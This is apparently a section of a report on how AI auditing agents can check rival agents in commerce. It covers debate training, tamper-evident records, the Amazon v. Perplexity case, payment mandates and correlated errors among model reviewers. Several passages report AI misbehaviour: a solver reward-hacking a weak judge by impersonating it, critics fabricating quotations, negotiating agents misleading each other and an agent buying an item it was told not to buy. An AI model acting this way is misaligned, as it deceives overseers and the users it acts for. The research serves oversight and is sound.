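In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while fewer of its answers were correct, a failure known as *reward hacking*. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. This resembles the prompt injection in the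 simulated shopping market, except that no person wrote the text. The solver learned to produce it because doing so increased its reward.

The researchers then trained a critic alongside the solver, using the same model, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward depended on the true answer. The gain was modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This stability matters more than the gain because someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't see a collapse coming.

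The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of between 50 and 150 words mostly stopped this, but it left less room to explain a subtle error. Some critics were told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. By late in training, they rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack.

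When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to short responses, the critic began to fabricate quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these fabrications. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they hadn't trained their critics to win, so replying probably matters more once a critic has learned to mislead the judge.

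Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also discuss 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems. The solver also became more accurate, but the critic's spurious objections increasingly fooled the judge. The two results differ partly because the models and problems were different, and they suggest that training with a critic doesn't automatically protect a judge.

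An honest critic can also fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded critics according to the true answers. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but were slow to learn how to persuade the judge.

A firm that tunes its auditing agent to win refunds would be rewarding it much as the researchers rewarded their critic. Telling the agent to be honest probably wouldn't be enough. A marketplace could limit the length of accusations, check quotations automatically and always let the supplier reply.

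### Different companies' models on opposite sides

In most of these experiments, the two debaters are copies of the same model. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the wider literature on AI systems that discuss questions together, found that 81.5% of studies used one base model for every participant and 27.8% mixed models, while some did both. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to rate how persuasive each was, but they measured the judge's accuracy on debates between copies of the same model.

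In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy with different companies' models on opposite sides. They paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and also paired two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. They used 620 expert-level questions on which one model in the pair was right and the other wrong, so each debater defended an answer it had given. The judges were two much weaker models, which got only 19.6% of the questions right on their own.

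| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate in which neither model could change its answer | 49.2% |
| Two separate reports, written without seeing the other's | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the three formats. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with the cooperative discussion. For rivals with a weak judge, separate written reports may be a better starting point than a live argument.

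Cooperative discussion had the best average, but it is poorly suited to an audit between rivals. The two models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and in the checks Jiang and colleagues report, the judge accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. The results therefore depended almost entirely on the models trying to find the truth, which the researchers assume they do. In an audit, a supplier's agent could refuse to concede, or the two agents could settle on a false answer that suits both owners.

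### When the debaters have owners

None of these experiments tested debaters whose owners had money at stake, or debates in which only one side had the evidence. In the science-fiction debates, both sides had read the whole story. A dispute before a sale, when only the supplier has the laboratory's results, is closer to consultancy. Debate is a much fairer comparison after delivery.

Most of the experiments also used debaters of similar ability. When people misjudged the science-fiction debates, it was most often because the debater who was right argued poorly. For the same reason, a small firm with a cheap agent could lose a case it deserved to win.

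The honest side may have a small natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect in its title for questions of moral judgment. In a commercial dispute, though, an agent's beliefs come largely from what its owner tells it. If a supplier gives its sales agent a false test report, the agent will argue for the report sincerely.

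Experiments also contain far more wrong answers than an ordinary market probably would. In the code and logic tests, the proposers' models got about 26–40% of the problems wrong when they answered alone. Suppose only 5 of every 100 modules are faulty, and a judge who hears from a critic rejects 80% of the faulty modules and 10% of the sound ones. The judge would reject four faulty modules and nine or ten sound ones, so most of the suppliers who lost would have delivered sound modules. A marketplace should therefore test its judge on mostly sound modules before letting it award refunds.

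## What can an auditing agent see, and what can it prove?

In most of the debate experiments, the researchers gave both sides their material, but a buyer's agent has to get its evidence from a supplier that may prefer to withhold it. The buyer's agent normally has only *black-box access* to the supplier's agent. It can see the agent's messages, actions and response times, but not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), private instructions or internal activity.

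Even from the outside, the purchasing agent can compare the sales agent's promises with the invoice, ask the same question twice, or notice that the price falls whenever it mentions a competitor. But it can't tell whether the supplier instructed the sales agent to misdescribe the security test or gave it a false report that it repeats in good faith. It can't even be sure that an AI agent wrote the messages. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

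Black-box checks work best when the auditor already knows the right answer. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) proposes such checks for a registry that records who owns each agent and which other agents may contact it. A dishonest operator could admit users without verifying their identity, ignore an owner's order to revoke an agent, or let a blocked agent through. To detect this, owners would run a few auditing agents that send the registry test requests. For example, an owner could block one of these agents and then have it ask for an introduction, which the registry should refuse.

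If the operator cheats on one request in a hundred and can't tell which requests are tests, 300 test requests have a 95% chance of exposing it. This kind of auditing left the registry with about 85% of its original capacity for the most common requests. Monitoring the registry's internal logs left about 95% but requires inside access. Copying the registry onto several machines that must agree on every answer gives the strongest protection, but it left only about 1%. Test requests can't expose an operator that secretly sells users' data while answering every request correctly.

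### Making a test report hard to fake

The firm buying the software module needs security test records that the supplier can't easily change. The supplier's own log is the weakest kind, because the supplier could have made it up. The laboratory's log is better, because the supplier would need the laboratory's help to alter it.

A *digital signature* protects the report from tampering on its way to the buyer. The laboratory computes the signature from the report and a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the supplier changes a single character of the report, the check fails. The supplier could still present a genuine report on an older release as a report on the current one, so the report should include a hash of the exact module the laboratory tested.

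A signature doesn't stop the laboratory from discarding a bad report and signing a better one later, perhaps to please a paying customer. A *hash-tree log* makes this much harder. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that it contains a particular report. Outside witnesses sign each new root after checking that entries have only been added. Without them, the operator could keep two versions of the log and choose which to show each customer. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs of website certificates.

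*Attested execution* guards against cheating during the test. The test runs in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the code that produced the output, so nobody can substitute an easier test unnoticed. Grigor and colleagues warn that attackers have extracted keys from such hardware, and anyone with a stolen key could sign false statements. A *cryptographic proof of inference* is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input, and it does not rely on the chip.

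For the supplier's security test, the steps could be as follows:

1. Before the test, the laboratory logs the hashes of release 4.2 and of the test program, and the witnesses sign the new root.
2. The laboratory runs the test in protected hardware, which signs a statement containing both hashes and a hash of the results.
3. The laboratory signs the full report and adds its hash to the log.
4. The supplier sends the firm the report, the hardware's statement and the hashes that connect them to the log.
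5. The purchasing agent checks all of these. After delivery, it hashes the module it received and compares the result with the hash in the report.

If the laboratory withholds a bad result, the log still shows a test with no report, and the purchasing agent can ask what happened. The comparison after delivery catches a supplier that had one version tested and shipped another. These checks are arithmetic, so the firm can leave them to ordinary software, which a hidden instruction in the report can't mislead. An AI agent still has to judge whether the test itself was sound.

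### When the supplier runs the agent

The firm might also want proof of where the sales agent's messages came from, because the supplier runs that agent and can swap the model, alter what the agent reads, or rewrite its answers. Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) for this situation. They assume the *host*, whoever runs the agent, is fully malicious but cannot break standard cryptography.

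In VET, each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and how to verify each one. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, so changing the model changes the identifier. The example document, for a trading agent, names a specific version of GPT-4o, the web address that serves it, and the public key of a notary that vouches for the messages exchanged. Each output comes with proofs of the steps behind it. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that the steps fit together.

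Many agents run only a little code themselves and send their questions to a model on another company's servers. For these agents, Grigor and colleagues recommend *Web Proofs*. The supplier's machine and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the model company, which neither can do alone. The supplier can read the exchange, but the notary can't. The notary then signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the exchange, and the supplier chooses which parts to show the firm. If the supplier has edited the model's reply, it won't match the fingerprint.

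This method requires no change to the model company's servers. A supplier could also use it to download its test report from the laboratory's website, which would show that the report came from there even if the laboratory didn't sign it.

| Mechanism | Tampering it stops | Who could still cheat | Cost compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own log | None by the supplier | The supplier | Very small |
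| Laboratory's signature | Editing or forging the report | The laboratory | Very small |
| Hash-tree log with witnesses | Deleting old entries, or showing customers different logs | A laboratory that keeps a test out of the log | Very small |
| Attested execution | Swapping the test program or a locally run model | The chip maker, or anyone who steals a key | About 1–1.3 times |
| Web Proof | Altering a reply from a website or model company | The website or model company, or a dishonest notary | About 2–5 times |
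| Cryptographic proof of inference | Swapping the model or altering its output | Nobody, unless the cryptography fails | About 100–10,000 times |

The last three overhead figures come from Grigor and colleagues. Only the Web Proof range is based on their own measurements, in which requests typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. A reply that normally takes four seconds would usually take less than twelve, which is fine for buying software but could be too slow for rapid trading. The figures for cryptographic proofs are rougher, and their low end is well below the estimate from Verde's developers.

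The researchers also built a working trading agent, VeriTrade, that produces a proof for every portfolio decision. It uses Web Proofs when the data exchanged includes secrets. For public data such as prices, it uses a method that needs fewer resources, in which protected hardware relays the request and certifies the reply.

### Genuine records can still mislead

A supplier that can't fake a record can still withhold it. VET's guarantees cover only the outputs that the host eventually delivers, and Grigor and colleagues leave suppression and delay unsolved. Suppose the security test is partly random, and a weak module passes it 30% of the time. A supplier that runs the test ten times has a 97% chance of at least one pass. It can then send the firm a passing result, with valid signatures and a valid proof of execution, and withhold the failures.

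Logging every test before it starts exposes this trick, but only for tests that go through the log. The supplier could still rehearse in private or at another laboratory. Rehearsing helps the supplier much less if the contract allows only one official run, on a named date, because the weak module would still fail that run 70% of the time.

Proving which code ran also doesn't prove that the code behaved well. The hardware's statement is just as valid for a test program that misses every serious attack. When well-known models haggled over rice, they misled each other constantly, and proof that the messages came from those models would not have made the messages more truthful. If the supplier has privately instructed its agent to exaggerate, a Web Proof that hides the instructions shows only that a real model wrote the exaggeration.

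VET also assumes that the outside services an agent uses work correctly and don't collude with the host. If the supplier secretly owns the laboratory, a Web Proof of the laboratory's report provides very little assurance. The purchasing agent therefore has to find out who controls each source, and company registers and contracts help with that more than cryptography does.

### Proving a fact without revealing the rest

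An honest supplier may have good reasons to withhold the full report, which could describe the module's design or list minor flaws that an attacker could use. Grigor and colleagues assume that the party checking a proof will follow the rules but may try to extract secrets, such as private prompts or access keys for a paid service. That assumption is sensible for a rival's auditing agent.

The simplest solution is *selective disclosure*. The laboratory adds a random number to each line of the report, hashes the lines separately, combines the hashes into a tree and signs the root. The supplier can then reveal the lines "release 4.2" and "severe findings: 0" and send only hashes for the rest. The firm can confirm that both lines belong to the signed report. The random numbers prevent the firm from checking guesses about the hidden lines against their hashes.

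However, the supplier chooses what to hide, so it could reveal that the module withstood the first seven attacks and conceal the results of the last three. The firm should agree with the supplier in advance on which lines it must reveal, and treat any missing line as a bad sign.

A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further by proving a fact about data while keeping all of the data hidden. Suppose the signed report gives each of 40 findings a severity score from 0 to 10. The supplier could prove to the firm that every score is below 7, and the firm would learn nothing else about the scores.

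These methods vary widely in maturity. Selective disclosure needs only hashes and signatures, which are already widely used. Web Proofs work with existing websites, and the Ethereum Foundation runs a public notary service, but the versions that Grigor and colleagues cite were still alpha releases. Protected hardware can already run state-of-the-art language models. Zero-knowledge proofs suit small calculations like the one about severity scores, but in 2025 systems for proving a neural network's output could handle only models roughly the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. A supplier can therefore prove facts about its test report today with fairly ordinary tools, but it would need protected hardware or a notary to prove which large model wrote a message.

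### May the agent enter at all?

An auditing agent can't check prices, listings or order records on a platform that shuts it out. The leading American case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that the agent was not welcome. Perplexity chose not to have the browser send a label that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out.

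The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that the agent is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The agent takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. It mattered to the ruling that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. A court might treat an auditing agent differently if it connected to a marketplace from its developer's servers.

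Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes retailers as having no statute that lets them bar agent traffic. This goes further than the ruling, which covers two statutes and one set of facts. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. As of late September, the lawsuit was continuing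 without the order that had kept Comet's agent out.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) attributes the block to concerns about security, privacy and transparency, and describes it as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

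Besides its commercial objections, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Neither a shopper nor Amazon can check Meta's claim from outside, but attested execution could at least show which code handles the passwords.

For now, a buyer's agent that works through the buyer's own browser and account probably doesn't break the federal hacking law in the western states, but the platform can still block the agent or enforce its terms against the buyer. If an auditing agent identifies itself, the platform can refuse it or show it better offers than ordinary customers see, but hiding what it is may breach the terms. Even an agent with full permission to shop has no right to see a seller's private test results.

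### What a payment mandate records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates evidence of what a buyer authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two linked records called *mandates*. A Checkout Mandate covers what the buyer is purchasing, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt.

Eco, a vendor's guide, describes how a purchase works. The agent sends the signed Payment Mandate for verification and gets back a credential for that payment. It passes the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which confirms that the checkout matches the one it created and starts the payment. Either side can use the receipts in a dispute. A buyer who won't be present signs limits in advance, such as which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy.

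Mandates don't capture everything a buyer tells an agent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The agent may have used a login permission the user granted weeks earlier, and the retailer couldn't see the new instruction.

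AP2 would help if the retailer required a mandate and the user had never signed one. But if the user had signed a mandate that let the agent buy shirts under $30, and then typed "don't buy" into the chat, the purchase would fit the mandate and the signed evidence would favour the retailer. The same problem arises when an agent picks a shirt that meets every written limit but is obviously not what the user wanted.

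The Fortune article proposes that the agent's provider translate each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve the limits before the agent starts. The systems would check them before every action and keep linked records, so that anyone could detect later changes to the records. This process would have stopped the shirt purchase, though users may approve a badly translated limit without reading it.

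The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the national standards institute, to identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. It would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the final charge.

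### Who decides the dispute

AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish liability for a mistake, but it doesn't decide who pays. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a summary of an earlier version, a card network, a digital wallet company or a government agency could judge the dispute. That version also included an illustrative table of who might be liable, which treated a wrong item differently depending on whether the user had approved it.

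A buyer who paid by card normally complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank and the merchant's bank exchange evidence under the card network's rules, and the network can make the final decision if they can't agree. This process is reasonably quick, but it decides only who bears the charge and doesn't determine whether a software module is secure. A firm that paid its supplier by bank transfer can't use it.

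On a marketplace, the operator usually decides disputes first, under terms both sides accepted when they joined, though it may earn a commission from the seller. If the contract names an arbitrator, the arbitrator can hear expert evidence about the module, and courts will generally enforce the decision. Courts are slower and more expensive, but they can order the supplier to hand over its test records, which the firm's auditing agent can't do.

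The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but it will rarely help in a dispute like this one. Systems the Act classes as high-risk must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

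An ordinary purchasing or sales agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act. An AI judge might be, because the high-risk list includes some systems that help courts or alternative dispute-resolution bodies interpret facts and apply the law. Even for high-risk systems, the logging rules don't require outside witnesses or hash trees, and they give regulators, but not the other party to a deal, a right to see the logs. A firm that wants its auditing agent to see a supplier's logs has to negotiate that access in the contract, along with who keeps the logs, for how long, and who settles disagreements.

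## What is lost when the auditor and the audited agent run on the same model?

A firm with complete, authentic records can still miss a flaw in them if its auditing agent has the same blind spots as the agent it is checking. Suppose the supplier's coding agent wrote the software module and the firm's auditing agent reviews it. The companies have opposing interests, but both rent the same model. If that model doesn't recognise a certain kind of unsafe file handling, the supplier's agent will write it and the firm's agent will approve it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which two systems miss the same fault for the same reason.

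The agents may also share a retrieval tool that cuts long documents short, or a safety filter that stops them from trying a realistic attack on the module. A shared model lets a dishonest supplier test hidden instructions on its own rented copy until one works.

Opposed interests still help an auditor find some faults when both agents run on the same model. If the sales agent claims that a test was passed and the laboratory's report shows a failure, the firm's agent can expose the lie by getting the report. In most of the debate experiments, copies of one model argued opposite sides, and they often helped the judge. Sharing a model does more harm when the auditor is looking for honest mistakes, which the supplier doesn't know about either.

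### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Even people working separately can make the same mistakes. One way to make critical software safer is to have several teams write the same program and take a majority vote of the outputs. Estimates of how well this works used to assume that programs written independently would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

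Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately but followed the same specification, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

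Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They tested only one small program, and they concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

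### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

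*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in models used as judges. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, the Llama model had done better, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. Two more capable agents may still miss less between them, because each makes fewer mistakes, but the second agent's check adds less than it seems to.

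Switching to an auditor built on a different company's model may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They measured the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The researchers read these verdicts from the models' internal activity. When they used a second method to read that activity, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

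The explanation is that joint mistakes also depend on how often each reviewer is wrong. If the two reviewers miss faults with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the supplier's agent and the firm's agent each miss 10% of faults. If the correlation between their misses is 0.36, both miss the same 4.2% of faults. If the firm switches to a model from a different family and the correlation falls to 0.26, that share drops to 3.3%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the firm's agent misses only 5% of faults, the share drops to 2.9%. The pairs in the experiment jointly accepted from 0.5% to 29% of false claims, so a firm would do better to test specific pairs than to rely on the name of a model's developer.

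Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both accept only the false claim, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right. In the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved a rate of at least 11%.

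### Does a model go easy on its own work?

A model that reviews its own output might also favour it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that three models could pick out their own text more often than chance, and that the better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own text. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that bias was hard to separate from quality in early studies, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

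Later results are mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias either way. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that self-preference is real but small, varies between models and comes largely from style.

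A small average bias can still matter in an audit. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes earlier research which found that models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified, but does harm when the model is wrong. Those are the cases where a firm needs a second reviewer.

A different model isn't automatically a better reviewer, though. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had two models review and revise each other's programs as well as their own.

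| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was better at programming here. GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably but made Claude's worse. A firm that picks a weaker auditor just because it comes from another company could therefore get more false alarms and no more real findings.

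### Nine judges, two votes

A marketplace might try to solve the problem by asking many models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a formula from survey sampling:

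effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of reviewers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, nine reviewers count as nine, and if *r* is 1, they count as one. On the sentence task, *r* was 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. On a second task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, *r* was 0.44:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 ≈ 1.99.

More reviewers would hardly help. At the same correlation *r*, 100 models would count as 2.24 independent votes, and no number of models could count as more than 1/*r*, or about 2.27.

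On the sentence task, the nine judges were unanimous 319 times and wrong in 9.1% of those cases. Kohli estimates that unanimous independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

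In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. The average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Neither experiment involved an audit, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ in tasks such as code review.

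### Different models, same records

Two unrelated models will also fail together if they read the same wrong data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared the two problems directly. In their simulation, an agent proposed an action, such as changing who had access to a system, and two checks had to approve it. Some of the data was out of date, so an approval that someone had withdrawn might still appear valid. The researchers varied whether the second check used a different model, a separate source of data, or both. These are the shares of unsafe actions that both checks approved:

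| | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Same data source | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Separate data source | 33.3% | 22.9% |

In the simulation, a separate source helped much more than a different model. However, the simulation deliberately included stale data, and the checkers were small models with about four billion parameters. A follow-up test of the same models on financial documents didn't reproduce the benefit of a separate source. Still, a firm that can afford only one improvement should consider getting the test results directly from the laboratory before paying for a second model to read the supplier's copy.

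### Grading three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade who controls the auditor on a scale of 0 to 3. They also grade what the auditor shares with the audited agent and how hard the evidence is to alter.

| Grade | What the two systems share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The audited agent's own account |
| 1 | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | Ordinary logs that the operator or provider could rewrite |
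| 2 | At most a cloud service, with another company's model and different tools | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | No AI components, with fixed checks and a separate route to the data | Signed records from attested execution |

The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades. If either side won't disclose its components, the middle scale can't go above 1, because an auditor can't assume that unknown components are different. This rule is a serious problem for rival audits because suppliers often keep their agents' models secret. The firm could choose an unusual model and still be unable to show that the supplier hadn't chosen it too.

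The single grade can also hide large differences between audits. In a numerical study of their scheme, Ghanem and Al-Bander found that audits with an overall grade of 1 would catch from 0% to 51.6% of the faults they were worst at finding. They therefore advise auditors to publish all three grades.

### Three audits of a procurement agent

The same study covers three audits of the procurement agent that matches purchase orders with invoices and goods receipts. In the first audit, the agent reports on itself and scores 0 on every scale. In the second, an internal team uses another agent from the same model family, reads the provider's logs, and scores 1, 0 and 1. In the third, an outside firm uses a different company's model, fixed matching rules and attested records, and scores 2, 3 and 3.

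The study gives the self-report no credit. For the other two audits, it calculates the chance of finding and reporting a fault that the procurement agent missed:

| Fault | Internal team, same model family | Outside firm, different model and fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction suppresses a warning | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice with altered payee details | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Operator rewrites the log | 0% | 90.0% |
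| The two agents secretly coordinate | 0% | 77.3% |

These percentages are calculated from assumed values, not measured in real audits. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and the procurement agent misses 10%, or 100. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 of those misses have a common cause that also defeats a second agent from the same family. The second agent catches an average of 9.9 of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what its agent finds, so an average of 5.9 are reported.

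The estimate for the outside firm assumes that only five of the 100 misses have a common cause. The firm's agent catches about 85.9 of the 100, and the firm reports 90% of those, or 77.3. The zeros in the internal audit have a different cause: ordinary logs would contain no trace of either fault.

Other reasonable assumptions change the results a lot. The internal team's 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The outside firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8% if its fixed rules make no difference to faults they don't check. The study also leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors might find for themselves.

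Two other cases in the study are closer to a rival audit. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of hidden instructions, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with a different model, fixed rules and attested records finds and reports 51.6%. The figures depend on the same assumptions, but the reasoning is sound, because a strong motive to find a fault doesn't help much if the auditing agent can't recognise it.

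### Is there a limit to what more reviewers can find?

Switching the auditor to another company's model doesn't remove the shared causes of failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate from Kohli's panel that these causes could account for as much as 46% of a reviewer's misses even when the models come from different companies. In an engineering standard for safety systems, the expected share is about 0.5% to 5% for electronic components of different designs. The 46% estimate comes from judging text, so it may not apply to audits.

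If it does, and each reviewer misses 10% of faults, then up to 4.6% of all faults would get past every reviewer, however many the firm hired. The share could be lower, because the same correlation could arise if faults vary gradually in difficulty. In that case, 0.94% of faults would get past all nine reviewers in a team of nine, compared with 4.64% if there were a fixed set of faults that no reviewer could see. To tell these possibilities apart, a firm would have to test at least three reviewers together.

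Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen also measured how often this happened among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The rate is uncertain with so few problems, but it suggests that some mistakes are common to nearly every model on the market.

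### When a fixed rule beats another model

A few lines of ordinary software can catch some faults better than any number of models. A program can compare the bank details on each invoice with the supplier's record and stop the payment if they differ. It shares no training with the procurement agent, a persuasive note can't change its result, and anyone can rerun it. This is why Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade requires fixed checks as well as different models.

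Timing can matter too. Zheng and colleagues tested agents on a real database where another program could withdraw an approval after the last check but before the agent acted. A vote by two models beforehand couldn't prevent the agent from acting on a withdrawn approval. A fixed rule that checked every condition at the moment the agent acted allowed no unsafe actions in 216 trials. A narrower rule that didn't check approvals stopped only the problems it covered.

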